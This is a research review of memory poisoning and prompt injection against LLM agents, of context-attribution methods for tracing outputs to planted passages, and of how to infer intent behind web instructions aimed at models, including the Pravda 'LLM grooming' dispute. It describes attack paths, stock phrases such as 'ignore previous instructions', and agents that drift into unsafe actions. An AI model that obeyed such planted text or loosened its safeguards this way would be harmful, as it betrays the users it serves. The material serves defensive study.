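The Harm Score is the sum of the scores of all changed files. For example, if a conversation adds a line to the main memory file (weight 3) that makes the agent less likely to ask permission (severity 2), doesn't affect tool use (severity 0), and makes the agent more likely to act on its own (severity 1), the score is 3 × (2 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 3. The maximum score for one file of that weight is 9.

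| Model | Everyday conversation | Same conversation with a planted item, average of four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.54 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 6.36 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 4.46 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that routine conversations can do nearly as much harm as an explicit injection. But the conversations with an injection contain the same everyday turns, so the table shows that the injection added little harm. Comparing the two sources of harm would also require placing the injection in a conversation that doesn't otherwise change the agent's defaults.

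The researchers built the everyday conversations around seven patterns by which safeguards can weaken, including "confirmation erosion" and "context expansion", so the conversations weren't a random sample of ordinary use. As a check, they took 50 harmless conversations from two public collections of real chats and had them expanded to 24 turns. These produced lower scores, but still some risky changes for every model.

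The score measures the files, not the agent's later behavior. In a small comparison with human judgment, it flagged 86.7% of the changes that most annotators considered risky, but it also often flagged changes they considered minor.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents that save lessons from completed tasks and reuse them. Although all the tasks were harmless, the agents' rate of unsafe behaviour rose sharply early on, and no model returned to its initial level of safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a customer service agent with accumulated memories began offering refunds that customers hadn't requested. Another agent's safety held steady until round 60, when it collapsed. The researchers take this as a sign that a specific experience can trigger the change.

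Preferences may last longer than false facts because nothing in the model's training contradicts the preferences. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports tests on 20 models in which the models corrected false facts that conflicted with their knowledge, while planted preferences and instructions persisted 100% of the time over ten turns.

Xu and colleagues' remedy, StateGuard, also acts when the agent writes to its store. After each interaction, one or three separate models review the changes to the files and undo any they classify as dangerous. The strictest version cut the Harm Score to between 0.03 and 0.14 and missed only 4% to 5% of the dangerous changes. But it also undid 49% to 61% of the harmless ones, so the agent would lose much of what its user wanted it to remember. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead of undoing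 them.

### Harm from benign inputs without stored memory

An unstated condition can cause lasting harm even if the agent has no long-term memory. In the example from Jones and colleagues, the user never said that the change should apply to only one account, and the agent allowed password logins across the whole machine. The new setting stays on the computer after the session ends.

AutoElicit, a rewording program, started with 66 ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. For each task, models proposed plausible harms and small changes of wording that could make those harms more likely, which gave 361 starting variations. The program revised each variation for up to ten rounds, and other models checked the record of every attempt for harm.

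The main results for two of the agents cover only tasks whose original wording caused no harm in five runs. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, 58 of the 66 tasks met this condition. Given that pass rate, ten independent repeats of the original wordings would be expected to cause harm on at most about 23% of those 58 tasks. AutoElicit's rates were well above that, so the rewording made a real difference. OpenAI's Operator agent misbehaved on 81.6% of the variations of operating-system tasks and 67.8% of the variations of multi-application tasks. For Claude 4.5 Opus, tested on a smaller sample, the rates were 85.0% and 86.7%.

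Automated judges overstated some of the results. Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of the harms they checked. One test of Claude 4.5 Opus used the operating-system variations that had previously led to the worst harms. The success rate was 93.3% according to the automated judges and 56.7% after human verification.

The researchers also tested 117 verified wordings on seven other agents, with three attempts each. Depending on the agent, 35.0% to 53.8% of the wordings caused harm at least once. Different agents evidently share some weaknesses, such as deleting too much after a vague request to clean up.

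### Memory planted by an attacker

An attacker can use the same path that user B's definition took. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, divide this path into four stages: text enters the system, the agent saves it, a later session loads it, and it changes what the agent does. In their tests, agents saved planted content in 77.4% of cases. Later sessions loaded 86.3% of the saved content, and 64.6% of the loaded content had the intended effect, for an overall success rate of 41.9%. B's definition goes through the same stages, although B didn't write it for that purpose.

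Consolidation can disguise where an entry came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells an agent to resume a certain workflow whenever it sets up monitoring, which the stored note then describes as the user's own workflow. In one set of tests, small open models that were not told to track sources made at least 95.8% of such notes look like user history or something similarly trustworthy.

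Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, found the same loss in harmless material. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories, with the same claim in both histories of each pair. In one history the user states the claim, for example that the user lives in Seattle. In the other it comes only from a source that can't speak for the user, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion. They tested 49 combinations of a model and a method of writing memories, and 48 stored at least some of the claims that didn't come from the user with more authority than their source justified. On average, the systems left out 74.0% of these claims, stored 17.8% with too much authority and stored 8.2% correctly. About two-thirds of the claims that reached memory had therefore lost the information that should have limited their use.

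The researchers then gave agents memories with the source removed, along with a task that depended on the claim, such as updating the user's profile. The agents acted in 50.3% of the cases where the original source didn't permit it and 49.4% of those where it did. The two rates should be close, because once the source is gone the agent has almost the same text in both cases.

A stored attack can also be hard to detect in the later session. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, point out that when the attack takes effect, the new request and everything the agent reads while handling it may be harmless. Inspecting memory entries one at a time may not reveal the attack either. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) studies attackers who submit a series of harmless tasks, so that each lesson the agent stores is harmless by itself but the combination makes the agent less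 safe.

An accidental entry and a planted one can be identical. Under one of Yang and colleagues' conventions, a billing summary reports total cost as twice the contracted amount. A clerk who needs this for a report and a saboteur who wants colleagues to get doubled figures could type the same sentence, and the agent would store the same question and code. A record of who wrote the entry would identify the account but wouldn't show why the person wrote it.

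## Tracing an output to the passages that caused it

When user C gets the wrong patient count, an investigator can see the answer and everything in the agent's context, but not which entry caused the mistake. Context attribution scores each part of the context by how much it contributed to a particular output. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a research problem and distinguishes contributive attribution, which looks for the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which looks for text that supports it, as a citation does. Tracing influence requires contributive attribution because the text that caused a statement may not support it. For example, if a model misreads a clause in a lease and tells the tenant that pets are allowed, no passage supports the answer, but removing the misread clause would change it.

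### Removing one passage at a time

The most direct method is to remove a passage and see how much less likely the original answer becomes. If p(S) is the probability of that answer when the context contains only the passages in the set S, the leave-one-out score is

score of passage i = ln p(all passages) − ln p(all passages except i)

Some researchers subtract the probabilities themselves instead of their logarithms. Because the answer already exists, a single run of the model over the text, called a forward pass, gives the probability of each token in the answer. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. A context of n passages takes n + 1 forward passes, one with the full context and one with each passage removed. In TyDi QA, one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' datasets, the context is a Wikipedia article with an average of 166 sentences, so removing one sentence at a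 time would take about 167 forward passes for a typical answer.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out scoring. It reuses stored calculations for the text before each removed passage, which saves about half the work without changing the scores. It can also score whole paragraphs first, then score single sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. A smaller model from the same family can estimate the scores or only filter out passages that seem unimportant. Together, these shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times faster. However, they are designed to reproduce leave-one-out scores, so they also reproduce that method's errors.

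### Removing random subsets

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, removes many passages at once. It splits the context into sentences and creates, for example, 32 shortened versions, keeping each sentence with probability 1/2. The model then computes the probability p of the original answer for each version. ContextCite converts these probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits a linear formula:

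log-odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if the version includes sentence i and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score.

ContextCite fits its weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. If only a few sentences matter, this lets it fit more weights than it has measurements, which would normally be impossible. The number of versions needed then grows in proportion to k × ln n, where k is the number of sentences that matter and n is the total. In one example, 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the answer.

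Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring takes 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, although the runs can be done in parallel and the same runs can score every statement in the answer. They also describe two ways the scores can mislead. Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the next one, for example by making "he" refer to a different person. Also, if an answer says that someone was born in 1990 and is therefore 34, the age may not trace back to any passage, because the model can calculate it from the birth year it has just written.

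### Two copies of a false claim

Repetition is a more serious problem. Suppose two passages make the same false claim. The model repeats the claim with probability 0.1 if it sees neither passage, and 0.9 if it sees one or both. Removing just one passage leaves the probability at 0.9, so each has a leave-one-out score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, even though removing both would lower the probability by 0.8.

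Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this result. They add the passages one at a time, record how much each raises the probability, and average over every possible order:

Shapley value of i = average of [p(earlier passages and i) − p(earlier passages)]

Two copies can be added in two orders. In either order, the first copy raises the probability by 0.8 and the second adds nothing. Each copy therefore gets an average of (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4, and the two values add up to the total effect of 0.8.

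Each copy's score falls further as more copies are added, at a rate that depends on the method. With m copies, a given copy comes first in 1/m of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.8/m. In a random-subset method such as ContextCite, a copy makes a difference only when all the others are missing, which happens in 1 of every 2^(m−1) subsets. The table gives the score of each copy, measured in probability and ignoring the LASSO penalty. The last column compares a context containing only that copy with an empty context.

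| Copies | Leave-one-out | Random subsets | Shapley | Copy on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.8 |

Testing each passage on its own fails when an answer depends on two passages together. If one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone is enough to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie.

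An attacker who plants the same lie on two pages can therefore hide both pages from leave-one-out. The same thing happens without an attacker when two encyclopedias give the same date. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one passage is a planted command to output a television series' release date and another is an ordinary sentence that states the same date. Either passage is enough to produce the answer, so leave-one-out can score both close to zero, although one influence is deliberate and the other incidental. Shapley values would detect both passages but wouldn't show which one was planted.

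### Testing the scores

Researchers usually judge attribution methods by two tests, both of which involve removing more text. One removes the k highest-scoring passages together:

top-k drop = ln p(all passages) − ln p(all passages except the top k)

A larger drop means the method has picked out passages that matter more. The other test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), checks predictions about new random subsets. For each subset, the researchers add up the scores of the remaining passages and treat the total as a prediction. The LDS is the rank correlation between these totals and the measured probabilities of the answer. It is 1 if the method ranks all the subsets correctly and around 0 if its predictions are no better than chance.

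Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite with 32 subsets generally matched or beat the alternatives on both tests. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports LDS values of 0.87 to 0.97 for ContextCite with Llama 3 8B on three datasets, and 0.76 to 0.88 for AttriBoT.

They also argue that both tests favour methods built in a similar way. Exact leave-one-out can't be beaten on the top-1 test because it has already tried removing each passage on its own. ContextCite has an advantage on the LDS because its weights are fitted to predict the effect of removing random subsets. A test that removes only one passage also doesn't penalise leave-one-out for missing both copies of a repeated claim.

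### Using attention weights

Scoring passages by attention weights takes less computation. Each attention head in a language model divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens processed so far, and these weights determine how much information the head takes from each token. Averaging the weights over all heads gives a rough score for each passage, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this worked much better for Llama-3-8B than for Phi-3-mini. A token can also receive a lot of weight without changing the answer.

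Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore trained a method called AT2 to learn which heads are informative:

score of passage i = Σ θₕ × Aₕ(i), summed over all heads h

Aₕ(i) is the total weight that head h gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficients θₕ come from training on the measured effects of random removals. With 2,000 examples and 32 removals for each, training takes about 64,000 forward passes, but scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one pass. After about 2,000 answers, AT2 has used less computation than running 32 passes for each answer would have. On the two usual tests, AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many removals for each answer.

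### Finding planted text after an attack

Once someone has noticed a bad output, attribution can help find the text that caused it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their attribution method, ContextCite, on contexts that each contained one planted text. It gave that text the highest score in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 automatically optimised ones on Phi-3-mini, and in 90 of 91 attacks on Llama-3-8B.

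TracLLM is designed for longer contexts and several planted texts. It divides the context into groups of passages and scores each group. It then keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and repeats until every group contains one passage. With 200 passages and K = 5, it would start with eight groups of 25 and finish in six rounds. If it averaged Shapley values over 20 random orders in each round, the search would take at most 1,160 forward passes, compared with 4,000 for scoring all 200 passages individually.

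TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of a passage's contributions across the orders. In the two-copy example, this would raise each copy's score from 0.4 to 0.8, because the orders in which it comes second would no longer count. TracLLM then combines three methods (leave-one-out, each passage on its own, and Shapley values) by taking the highest score. Wang and colleagues prove that a search based on exact Shapley values will find all the planted texts under three conditions, the first two of which real models seldom meet: any one planted text always produces the answer, the answer never appears without one, and K is at least the number of planted texts.

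*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) returned to attention weights. Each head's weights add up to 1, so when several passages support the same answer, the attention is split among them. AttnTrace reduces this effect by drawing 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, so that if five passages were planted, a sample contains two of them on average. Within each passage, it uses only the five tokens that receive the most attention, because the weights on the rest are noisy. A passage's score is its average over the samples.

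The same research group developed TracLLM and AttnTrace and compared them with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B. For MuSiQue, they inserted five copies of an instruction to give a wrong answer into documents averaging about 11,000 words. For HotpotQA, they added five false texts per question to a large collection, from which the system retrieved 50 passages. Each method had to name five passages, and precision is the share of these that contained planted text.

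| Method | MuSiQue precision | Seconds | HotpotQA precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Shapley, 5 or 10 orders | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.75 | 145.5 |
| ContextCite, 500 subsets | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
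| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

Leave-one-out did badly, as expected from the two-copy example. Testing each passage alone was about 100 times faster than TracLLM on MuSiQue and equally precise, because each planted instruction was enough by itself to produce the wrong answer. When the researchers split the attack between two texts that worked only together, testing passages alone found 14% of the planted passages in the prompt injection test, while TracLLM found 95%.

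Asking the model which passages it relied on is less dependable. On another dataset, GPT-4o identified planted false statements with a precision of 0.88, but its precision fell to 0.50 when the planted texts also contained the sentence "Do not cite this passage."

AttnTrace needs access to a model's attention weights, which the makers of closed models don't provide, so Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to analyse those models' outputs. In a test with three planted instructions, removing the five passages AttnTrace identified cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero. They also tried the method on an 18,350-word research paper containing a hidden instruction to give a favourable review. AttnTrace took 36.2 seconds to rank the segment with the instruction first.

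Attribution can also trace attacks on an agent's memory. In a test with EHRAgent, the hospital-records agent from the cross-user experiments, the context included 50 memory entries, three of them malicious. Removing the five entries that TracLLM flagged reduced the AgentPoison attack's success rate from 93% to zero.

### When the model already knew the answer

The same answer can also come from a model's training, which removing passages can't undo. Suppose the model in the two-copy example would make the claim with probability 0.9 whether or not it had the passages. Leave-one-out, random subsets and Shapley values would then all give each copy a score of zero, because removing one copy or both doesn't change the probability.

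Trinh and colleagues created this situation by fine-tuning three open models on cybersecurity documents. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions, each with six passages, three from the training documents and three from documents the models hadn't seen. Four attribution methods ranked the passages for the original and fine-tuned versions of each model.

The researchers measured how well the two rankings agreed, giving the most weight to the top places. Identical rankings would score 1, and two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.32 on average. The scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, so the least consistent methods were hardly better than chance. After fine-tuning, scores generally fell for the three methods that depend on the probability of the answer.

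Trinh and colleagues regard these changes as a failure, because a passage that supports an answer still supports it after the model has learned the same facts. But if the score is meant to measure what caused the answer, a lower score can be correct, because the model can now produce the answer without the passage. The rankings may also be unstable partly because the scores are all close to zero, so small differences decide the order.

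A low score is ambiguous because the passage may be irrelevant or may repeat what the model already knows. When the researchers used the scores to decide whether each passage came from the training documents, the best result was 52% correct, against 50% for guessing. None of the methods was designed for this task, and the researchers had to devise their own rules for turning scores into labels. Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler check, which is to calculate the probability of the answer with no context. If it is high, the model could have given that answer without the passages.

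Attribution therefore probably works better for a planted lie that is new to the model than for ordinary text that repeats facts the model already learned.

### Influence without a responsible sentence

An answer may also depend on many sentences that each have a tiny effect. Suppose a document has 1,000 sentences, and each raises the log-odds of an answer by 0.004. Together they raise it from −2 to 2, which takes the probability from 12% to 88%. Removing any one sentence, as leave-one-out does, would lower the probability by only about 0.04 percentage points. ContextCite's LASSO penalty would tend to set such small weights to zero, even though the document as a whole caused the answer.

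Removing chapters or whole documents would reveal more of the effect but locate its source less precisely. The masking experiment by Geng and colleagues couldn't establish whether political books influence outputs this way.

Results for single words give some idea of how the methods perform when an answer depends on more pieces of text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite's LDS was lower for words than for sentences. They suggest that an answer may depend on many individual words, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

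A method that must return five passages will return five even if none of them matters much. An investigator can check whether they matter by removing them and seeing if the answer changes. For ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few random subsets of the passages to test whether the scores predict the results for that answer.

### Why planted text is an easier test

Wang and colleagues concentrated on attacks partly because they knew which texts were responsible, so they could calculate precision. But these attacks are unusually clear cases. The planted texts are short and push the model toward a specific wrong answer that it would rarely give otherwise, and the researchers look for the cause only when the attack has succeeded.

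Incidental influence often has none of these features. If ten earlier code reviews make a model slightly more likely to approve the next one, there is no list of responsible passages to compare with the scores. Researchers can remove reviews and measure the effect, but most of these methods also define influence by removal. Such a test can therefore show whether a method that uses little compute agrees with one that uses more, but it can't independently confirm which review was responsible.

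Scoring a method only on planted text can count a correct result as a mistake. In one of the attacks on Phi-3-mini, an optimised string was supposed to make the model refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York. ContextCite instead gave the highest score to an ordinary sentence in the article, about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The detection test recorded this as a miss, but the model refused even without the planted string, so ContextCite had apparently found the real cause.

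Some incidental influences also have an obvious source. Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce because its context included a joke from Reddit, and Wang and colleagues report that TracLLM can identify such comments. But these cases are almost as easy to trace as a planted instruction, because the strange answer closely matches one strange comment.

The cross-user experiments by Yang and colleagues could provide a harder test, because they show when one stored exchange changed the answer. Researchers could check whether an attribution method ranks that exchange first, even when other entries contain similar code. This would not test whether the method can trace influence spread over a long history.

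## Inferring who placed a text and why

Attribution can identify the passage behind an answer, but not who wrote it or whether they wanted to influence a model. Removing the Reddit joke about glue would change the pizza recipe in the same way whether a bored commenter or a saboteur posted it. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as how the text appears on the page, who controls the page, and what the writers have said about their aims.

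### How strongly a clue bears on intent

A clue supports one explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation than under the alternatives. By Bayes' rule, observing the clue multiplies the odds of intent by the ratio of the clue's probability with intent to its probability without intent.

Suppose a hotel's web page praises the hotel in white letters on a white background. If half of authors who write for models would hide praise this way, but only one in 100 other authors would, the white text multiplies the odds that the author was writing for models by 50. The same sentence in black type barely changes the odds, because hotels also praise themselves to human guests.

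Concealment is a useful clue to why a text was placed, but web pages also contain invisible text for ordinary reasons, such as image descriptions for blind visitors and programmers' notes. Phrases such as "if you are an AI" show that the text is meant for an AI, unless the page is a tutorial that quotes them. Identical wording on many sites suggests a common source, which could be a campaign, a popular plugin or a joke that people copied. Knowing who can edit each part of a page narrows down who could have added the text. Anyone can leave a comment on a forum, but normally only the people who run a server can change the technical information it sends with each page.

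### Instructions to models on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". Most of the data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They found 31,206 matches, then used rules and manual review to separate texts that worked as instructions to a model from those that only described or quoted instructions. This left 15,387 real instructions. The false matches included tutorials, documentation, code samples and news articles about prompt injection.

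Real instructions were rare, appearing on about one in 124,000 Common Crawl pages. The review sorted texts by their apparent purpose rather than their effect on a model. It would have counted the gerbil command in Willison's release notes as a false match because the command was an example for human readers, even though it changed a chatbot's answers.

Site operators placed 78.4% of the instructions. Another 20.1% were in material that other people post on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.4% were in comments and similar contributions. About half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page and browsers don't display. Most of these headers had invented names such as X-AI, so somebody almost certainly meant a machine to read them.

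It is less clear how many people were responsible. A header called X-LLM appeared on 1,017 hosts, and an instruction to return a fixed string indefinitely appeared on 1,018. The similar counts suggest that these are mostly the same hosts. They could come from one operator with a thousand servers, or from one piece of software with an odd default setting. Across the whole survey, 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions, but Khodayari and colleagues say their data does not show coordination.

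About 87% of the instructions were invisible to visitors. For 70%, this was because they were in headers, code comments or metadata, where a polite notice to crawlers would be just as invisible. Instructions in the main body of a page are better evidence about concealment. When the researchers loaded those pages, they could still find 2,939 such instructions, and 92% of them counted as hidden.

The test for hidden text was broad, however. Text counted as hidden if its contrast ratio was below 4.5 (a common accessibility minimum) or if it was outside the visible part of the browser window. Some of the "hidden" text may therefore have just been pale or further down the page.

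The researchers also grouped the instructions by apparent aim, which they inferred from the wording:

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt processing | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protect personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this content |
| Identify bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain word if you are an AI |
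| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore your instructions and do something else |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Give only a positive review |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt |

The numbers add up to more than the total because one instruction can have several aims. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 surveyed hosts with instructions must have had both kinds. A site owner who tells a scraper to return random numbers, for example, may only want to make the site useless to it.

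The survey can't show how common subtler methods are, because the researchers searched for phrases that try to replace the model's current task. They report that 99% of the instructions they found did this, but their search would have missed a page that steers models with ordinary-looking prose.

Few of the instructions worked. The researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, with each page in four formats. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for small models given the page as plain text. An instruction that doesn't change the output is still an attempt at deliberate influence, so the number of instructions on the web is a poor measure of their influence. The attack success rate has the opposite limitation, because it measures an attack's effect but not how often anyone tries it.

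Google published a similar scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. The company searched for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each text and whether it seemed out of place in the document, and had people review the results. The benign categories included pranks and helpful guidance, such as a request that AI summaries add relevant context. Other texts were meant to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One was meant to lure agents to another page that never finishes loading. The two malicious categories were data theft and destruction, which included commands to delete all the files on a user's computer.

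Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so this could be a rise from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Some of the rise could come from changes in which pages the archive covers.

Google thinks that most of the destructive commands came from people experimenting or playing pranks, because the commands were crude. But crudeness is better evidence of skill than of motive, since a prankster and an incompetent vandal could write the same command.

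### Recommendations planted in assistants' memories

Sometimes the purpose of a text is on public record. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. The prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links, which opened the visitor's own assistant with the prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company, for instance as a trusted source.

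Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including the CiteMET software package. The tools are marketed as helping websites "build presence in AI memory", so their purpose is clear. The intent of each company is slightly less certain, because a web designer could install a plugin without reading the prompt it adds.

Every case involved a real business, with no sign of hackers or scammers. The text reaches the assistant as the visitor's own message. If the assistant saves it and recommends the company weeks later, even an investigator who checks where the stored memory came from may think the visitor asked for it. Microsoft counted attempts and gives no success rate, but says that results varied between assistants and over time.

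### The dispute over the Pravda network

Intent is harder to establish when a text is in plain view and doesn't address a machine. Chatbots sometimes cite the Pravda network, a group of websites (about 150 by one count) that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. One explanation is "LLM grooming", in which the network publishes false claims so that chatbots will repeat them. The other is a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published so little that a chatbot finds nothing better.

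The best-known argument that grooming happens is NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The company, which tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It raised each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it and the rest did neither.

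NewsGuard gives several reasons to think that the network targets models:

- It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English sites had an average of only 955 visitors a month.
- According to Viginum, a French government agency, it uses search engine optimisation to make its pages more prominent.
- John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

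Viginum also attributes the network to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. This is good evidence of who controls the sites, but the evidence of their purpose is weaker. Search optimisation attracts human readers as well as chatbots. Dougan is known for other fake news sites, and NewsGuard doesn't show that he was speaking for Pravda's operators. The tiny readership is stronger evidence, although a contractor paid by the article might also produce a lot of text that nobody reads.

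The 33% figure doesn't show that grooming worked either. NewsGuard designed a third of the prompts to elicit misinformation, and it counted an answer as misinformation even if the answer repeated the claim with a warning. Only 56 answers linked to the network's false stories. Since Pravda copies its material from elsewhere, a chatbot can pick up the same claims without it. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that by NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian disinformation from other sources. Removing Pravda's copy of a claim may therefore not change a chatbot's answer, just as removing one of two passages that make the same false claim may not.

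Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, defend the other explanation. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, with four runs in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited Pravda. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The citations depended on the type of question:

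| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Detailed claims from pro-Kremlin sources | 5 | 160 | 20 |

One well-known claim, which many news organisations have covered, was that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. One detailed claim was that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would produce citations for all types of question. They also argue that a network trying to exploit gaps in coverage would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

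The pattern comes from only three questions about well-known claims. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, so the result may depend heavily on one product's search system. In this test, citing the network and supporting false claims were mostly separate problems. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never cited Pravda.

Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, also found few links to the Pravda network. Of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine, from four chatbots in five languages, 18% cited sources that the study attributed to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda. The questions covered broad subjects such as peace talks and refugees, on which chatbots have many other sources. State-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian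 view. NewsGuard's overall rate probably also depends on its mix of prompts. Maristany de las Casas concludes that outsiders have too little data to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

### Filling a gap on purpose

Grooming and a data void can both explain the same chatbot answer, because grooming is about why someone published a text and a data void is about why that text reached the chatbot.

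If a chatbot reads only the top ten search results, it won't see a Pravda article on a subject that 50 better-ranked pages cover, but it probably will see one on a subject nobody else has written about. This is true whether the operators were trying to reach chatbots, trying to reach human readers or only trying to meet output targets. The pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found is about as likely whether or not the operators meant to influence chatbots, so it is hardly evidence of their aims. It is better evidence against the claim that grooming has worked so well that Pravda displaces good coverage.

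Operators who publish on every subject may still be planning to exploit gaps in reliable coverage. They can't always predict which subjects reliable media will ignore. If translation costs almost nothing, they can publish everything and rely on search engines to return their articles where reliable coverage is missing.

The idea of a data void included manipulation from the start. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd describe manipulators who quickly fill one with conspiratorial content. According to Nieman Lab (2019), one of their five types of data void is the "strategic new term", which manipulators invent and surround with search-optimised content.

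Sadeghi gives a similar example. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. Denmark's Defence Command said that it had no such instructor, but several chatbots repeated the story. Nobody could have published reliable information about Hansen beforehand, because he didn't exist, so whoever invented him both created the gap and filled it. The deception was clearly deliberate, but we can't tell from it whether the inventor meant to deceive chatbots, newspaper readers or both.

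Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids and that some voids may be artificial. They only doubt that this explains their own results, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what Pravda's operators want and how much effect they have.

### Readers, crawlers and leaked plans

Later evidence weakens the argument from low readership. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) identified 919 websites outside the network that had linked to Pravda articles within a year. Analysts reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites, and 81% of these pages treated the linked article as credible. They included pages from The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. A site with few direct visitors can still reach many people if journalists and bloggers use it as a source, so the operators may have had human readers in mind.

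These links can also help Pravda's claims reach chatbots. ISD notes that search engines treat a link as a sign of trust, even when the linking page disputes the article. A magazine writer who cites Pravda by mistake could thus help put its claims into a chatbot's context without meaning to influence any model. If Pravda's operators meant to influence models, the influence is still deliberate, even though the writer helped unknowingly.

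Other evidence suggests that the operators want machines to read their pages. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, reports that the network's English site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes it easy to copy. The number of its articles in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that the network is "almost certainly" meant to shape models' answers. But the directory is weaker evidence than an instruction addressed to an AI, because ordinary news sites also provide directories to help search engines find their articles.

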